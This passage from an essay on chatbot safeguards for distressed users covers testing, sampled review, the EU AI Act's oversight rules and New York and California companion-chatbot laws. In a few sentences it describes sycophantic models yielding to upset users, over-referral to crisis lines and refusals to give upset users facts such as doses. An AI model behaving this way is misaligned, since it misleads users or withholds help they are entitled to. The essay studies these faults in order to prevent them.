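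Friction is easier to justify when the chatbot needs the user's reply. "How old is your baby?" takes a second to answer, and the right threshold depends on the answer. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey also said they valued follow-up questions.

### Waiting, second sources and other people

Delayed review means asking the user to look at an answer again when she is calmer. It suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to send a message, but not urgent ones, such as what to do about a baby's fever, where waiting is dangerous. If the woman who argued with her sister asked a chatbot to write an angry text, the app could offer to keep the draft until morning. Some Claude users regretted sending messages it had written for them, so the idea is plausible, but their regret doesn't show that a delay would have changed their minds.

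A second source takes more effort to check but gives the user something to compare the answer with. Extra web visits didn't seem to help in the obscure quiz by Yazan and colleagues, but a fever threshold should be easier to check, especially if the app shows the relevant line of official guidance beside the answer instead of a link she has to open. The software should copy that line directly, because a model that gets the number wrong could also summarise the source incorrectly. Asking another chatbot is a weaker check if both models make the same mistakes.

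A trusted person can notice things that a website can't detect, such as a user's habit of writing to her sister when she is angriest. But that person may be asleep at two in the morning, and some people turn to a chatbot because they have nobody to ask. An app that contacts someone automatically could also do serious harm if that person is the one the user is afraid of. The user should choose the contact in advance, while calm, and decide what the app may send.

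Professional help is the most useful option when the question is urgent. Denecke and Gabarron recommend automatic escalation for dangerous symptoms, but this is also only a proposal. Escalation can go wrong, as it did when a small Llama model responded to emotional medical questions by referring people to crisis support. Some users also can't reach or afford a professional. The chatbot should therefore give the best available answer first and then name a service that is open at that hour, so that the parent still has an answer if the call fails.

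### Safeguards that ask nothing of the user

Developers can train a model to hold a sound position when an upset user disputes it. The closest evidence that this can work is Anthropic's retraining of Claude. The company tested the new models on real conversations, and some of those users were probably upset. Such training could also make a model resist valid corrections. Developers can check for this by writing two versions of each objection in the same emotional tone, one from a user who is right and one from a user who is wrong.

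Before release, developers can also test whether emotional wording causes errors by asking each factual question twice, once calmly and once in a frightened message, with the facts unchanged. If the frightened wording turned 6% of answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, the error rate would rise by 2 points. With 2,000 questions, the margin of error on that rise would be about 1.4 points. With 500, it would be about 2.8 points, so the test could miss the effect.

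A second set of questions should be as messy as real ones and leave out details such as the baby's age, to test whether the model asks for them. Some tests should run over several turns, because sycophancy often appears only after the first reply. Even a thorough test covers only the faults its designers thought of, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update.

Sampled review can catch some of the errors that users don't report. Reviewers independent of the product team check a random sample of real answers, including those nobody complained about. If a fault affects one answer in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

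A simple random sample gives an imprecise error rate for distressed users if they are rare. Suppose they receive 10% of all answers and 20% of those are wrong. A sample of 1,000 answers would include about 100 of theirs, which gives a margin of error of 8 points on their error rate. If reviewers instead draw 500 answers from distressed users and 500 from others, the margin falls to 3.5 points. They can then weight each group by its real share of answers to estimate the overall error rate.

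Privacy is the main obstacle, because the conversations most worth reviewing are often the ones users would least like a stranger to read. Reviewing only conversations that users have agreed to share would help, but those users may differ from the rest, as people who press rating buttons do. Software could instead extract the factual question, remove identifying details and put the question to the model again. Specialists could then mark the new answer without reading the conversation, but this would also remove the emotional context that may have caused the error. Reviewers could restore some of that context by adding standard frightened or sad sentences, although they would then be testing an imitation of the original message.

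### The trained overseer in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

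The overseer in this law is someone chosen by the organisation using the AI system, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 14 refers to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. A caseworker who signs off on an AI recommendation about benefits could be an overseer. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by the German engineering association VDE, excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity", so a parent asking a chatbot about her own baby has no such role. A general chatbot will often fall outside the high-risk rules anyway.

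Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in Annex III of the Act, and at 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so the caseworker's employer may have years to prepare.

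Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. If telling people to stay sceptical changes their behaviour as little as it did in Peters and Scharlau's study, a training slide won't help the caseworker much. Article 14 also doesn't mention the overseer's emotional state, although a caseworker who has just finished an abusive phone call may be distressed too. An auditor could reasonably ask the employer to measure how many planted errors its overseers catch on an ordinary working day.

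### Companion-chatbot laws in New York and California

The two states' first companion laws deal more with what a chatbot discloses and how it handles a crisis than with whether its answers are right. New York's law, which has applied since 5 November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The notice must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if the interaction continues, though the opening notice is required no more than once a day.

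California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd explain in *SB 243* that the law covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and exempts several common kinds of chatbot. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists the law's main duties as disclosure, protocols against harmful content such as material about suicide, and annual reports. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) reports that operators must give further notifications when they know a user is a minor.

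Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must report annually how many times they referred users to a crisis service, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. This number will be hard to interpret because a chatbot that sends everyone who mentions a bad day to a helpline would make more referrals than one that recognises real emergencies. The count also doesn't measure whether anybody got help.

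Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that private individuals can sue under California's law, while only the attorney general can seek penalties under New York's.

Both states went further in 2026, mainly for children. New York's governor signed a law on 28 October that bans twelve categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The ban can also apply to adults, because it covers users whose age the company has not checked (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026). The law's definition of a chatbot includes products that companies don't market as companions.

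California's September package includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Levy reports that the package also requires developers to assess a model's risk to children and submit to an independent audit. Such an audit would not depend on users noticing problems, and a similar one could check answers to adults.

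The future of state AI laws is uncertain. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a federal executive order that set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. The order doesn't itself override state laws, though an act of Congress could.

### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

Reminders could help someone who has been absorbed in a conversation for hours by giving her a pause to reconsider what she has read. A permanent disclaimer did reduce overreliance, which offers some indirect support, but that disclaimer was about errors, while the New York notice is about what the user is talking to.

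Most users already know they are talking to a machine, including attached ones such as Sabrina, whom de Ruiter interviewed. Knowing that a machine produced the 39°C figure doesn't help them see that it is wrong, and might even make it more credible to people who think of machines as objective. A reminder could also hurt someone who has just told a companion chatbot about a death. She might take "you are not communicating with a human" as a rejection and stop talking before the chatbot suggests calling somebody.

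The three-hour interval also means that people with short conversations, such as the parent, will see only the opening notice. To find out whether reminders do more good than harm, researchers would have to assign them at random, deliver some just after a painful disclosure, and measure both error detection and mood. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required that users of certain systems be told they are dealing with an AI, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

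### The autonomy objection

Designers of safeguards for distressed users can easily slip into assuming that distressed adults can't think for themselves, which the evidence doesn't support. The best-known experiments on anxiety and bad advice rest on data that nobody can check, mild sadness may make people more careful, and no study has shown that frightened users catch fewer of a chatbot's errors. Someone asking about her baby or sister may also know far more about the situation than the safeguard's designers.

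Treating her as incapable could harm her. If a chatbot won't tell her a medication dose because she sounds upset, she may guess it. If it answers every sad message with a helpline number, she may learn to hide her feelings, along with details that would have improved the answer. She also has a right to make decisions that others consider unwise, including cutting off a sister that a panel of therapists would tell her to forgive.

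Software that detects distress will also make errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are distressed, and the software correctly flags 80 of them but wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. More than half of the 170 people flagged are not distressed. Detection may bring legal duties too. The AI Act lists emotion recognition in Annex III, but the Act's definition covers inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, and not from typed words alone.

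The objection is strongest against safeguards that restrict what a person can learn or do. It is much weaker against giving her the correct fever threshold, since a wrong number undermines her decision more than any warning would. Companies can avoid much of the conflict by basing safeguards on the question instead of the person's mood. Everyone who asks about a fever in a ten-week-old baby, calm or frightened, should get the checked threshold and the phone line. The choice is harder when someone's life is in immediate danger, and a company may then be justified in interrupting a person who would prefer to be left alone.

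### A decision procedure for product teams and auditors

1. List the questions on which a wrong answer could cause serious harm before anyone outside the chat could step in, such as infant fevers, medication doses and legal deadlines. Assume that the user says nothing. If the result is unacceptable, add a fixed rule, a checked source or a human that works without her objection.
2. Ask the model the same questions in calm, frightened and sad wording, with and without a mistaken belief, over several turns. If errors rise, fix the model before studying the users.
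3. Measure how often users dispute right answers as well as wrong ones, and how the model responds. If the net-benefit formula gives a negative result, an objection should trigger a check against a source and not change the answer by itself.
4. Find out whether users fail to recognise errors or recognise them and keep quiet. In the first case, show them evidence or check the answer without them. In the second, make objecting easier.
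5. Before adding a prompt or a delay, test how many people leave and what they do next. Exempt urgent questions.
6. After every model change, have independent reviewers mark a random sample of answers that drew no complaint, with extra cases from emotional conversations and strict limits on what reviewers can read.

An auditor should ask for the results of steps 2, 3 and 6. If the company can produce only a disclaimer and a count of complaints, it has not shown that its users are protected.
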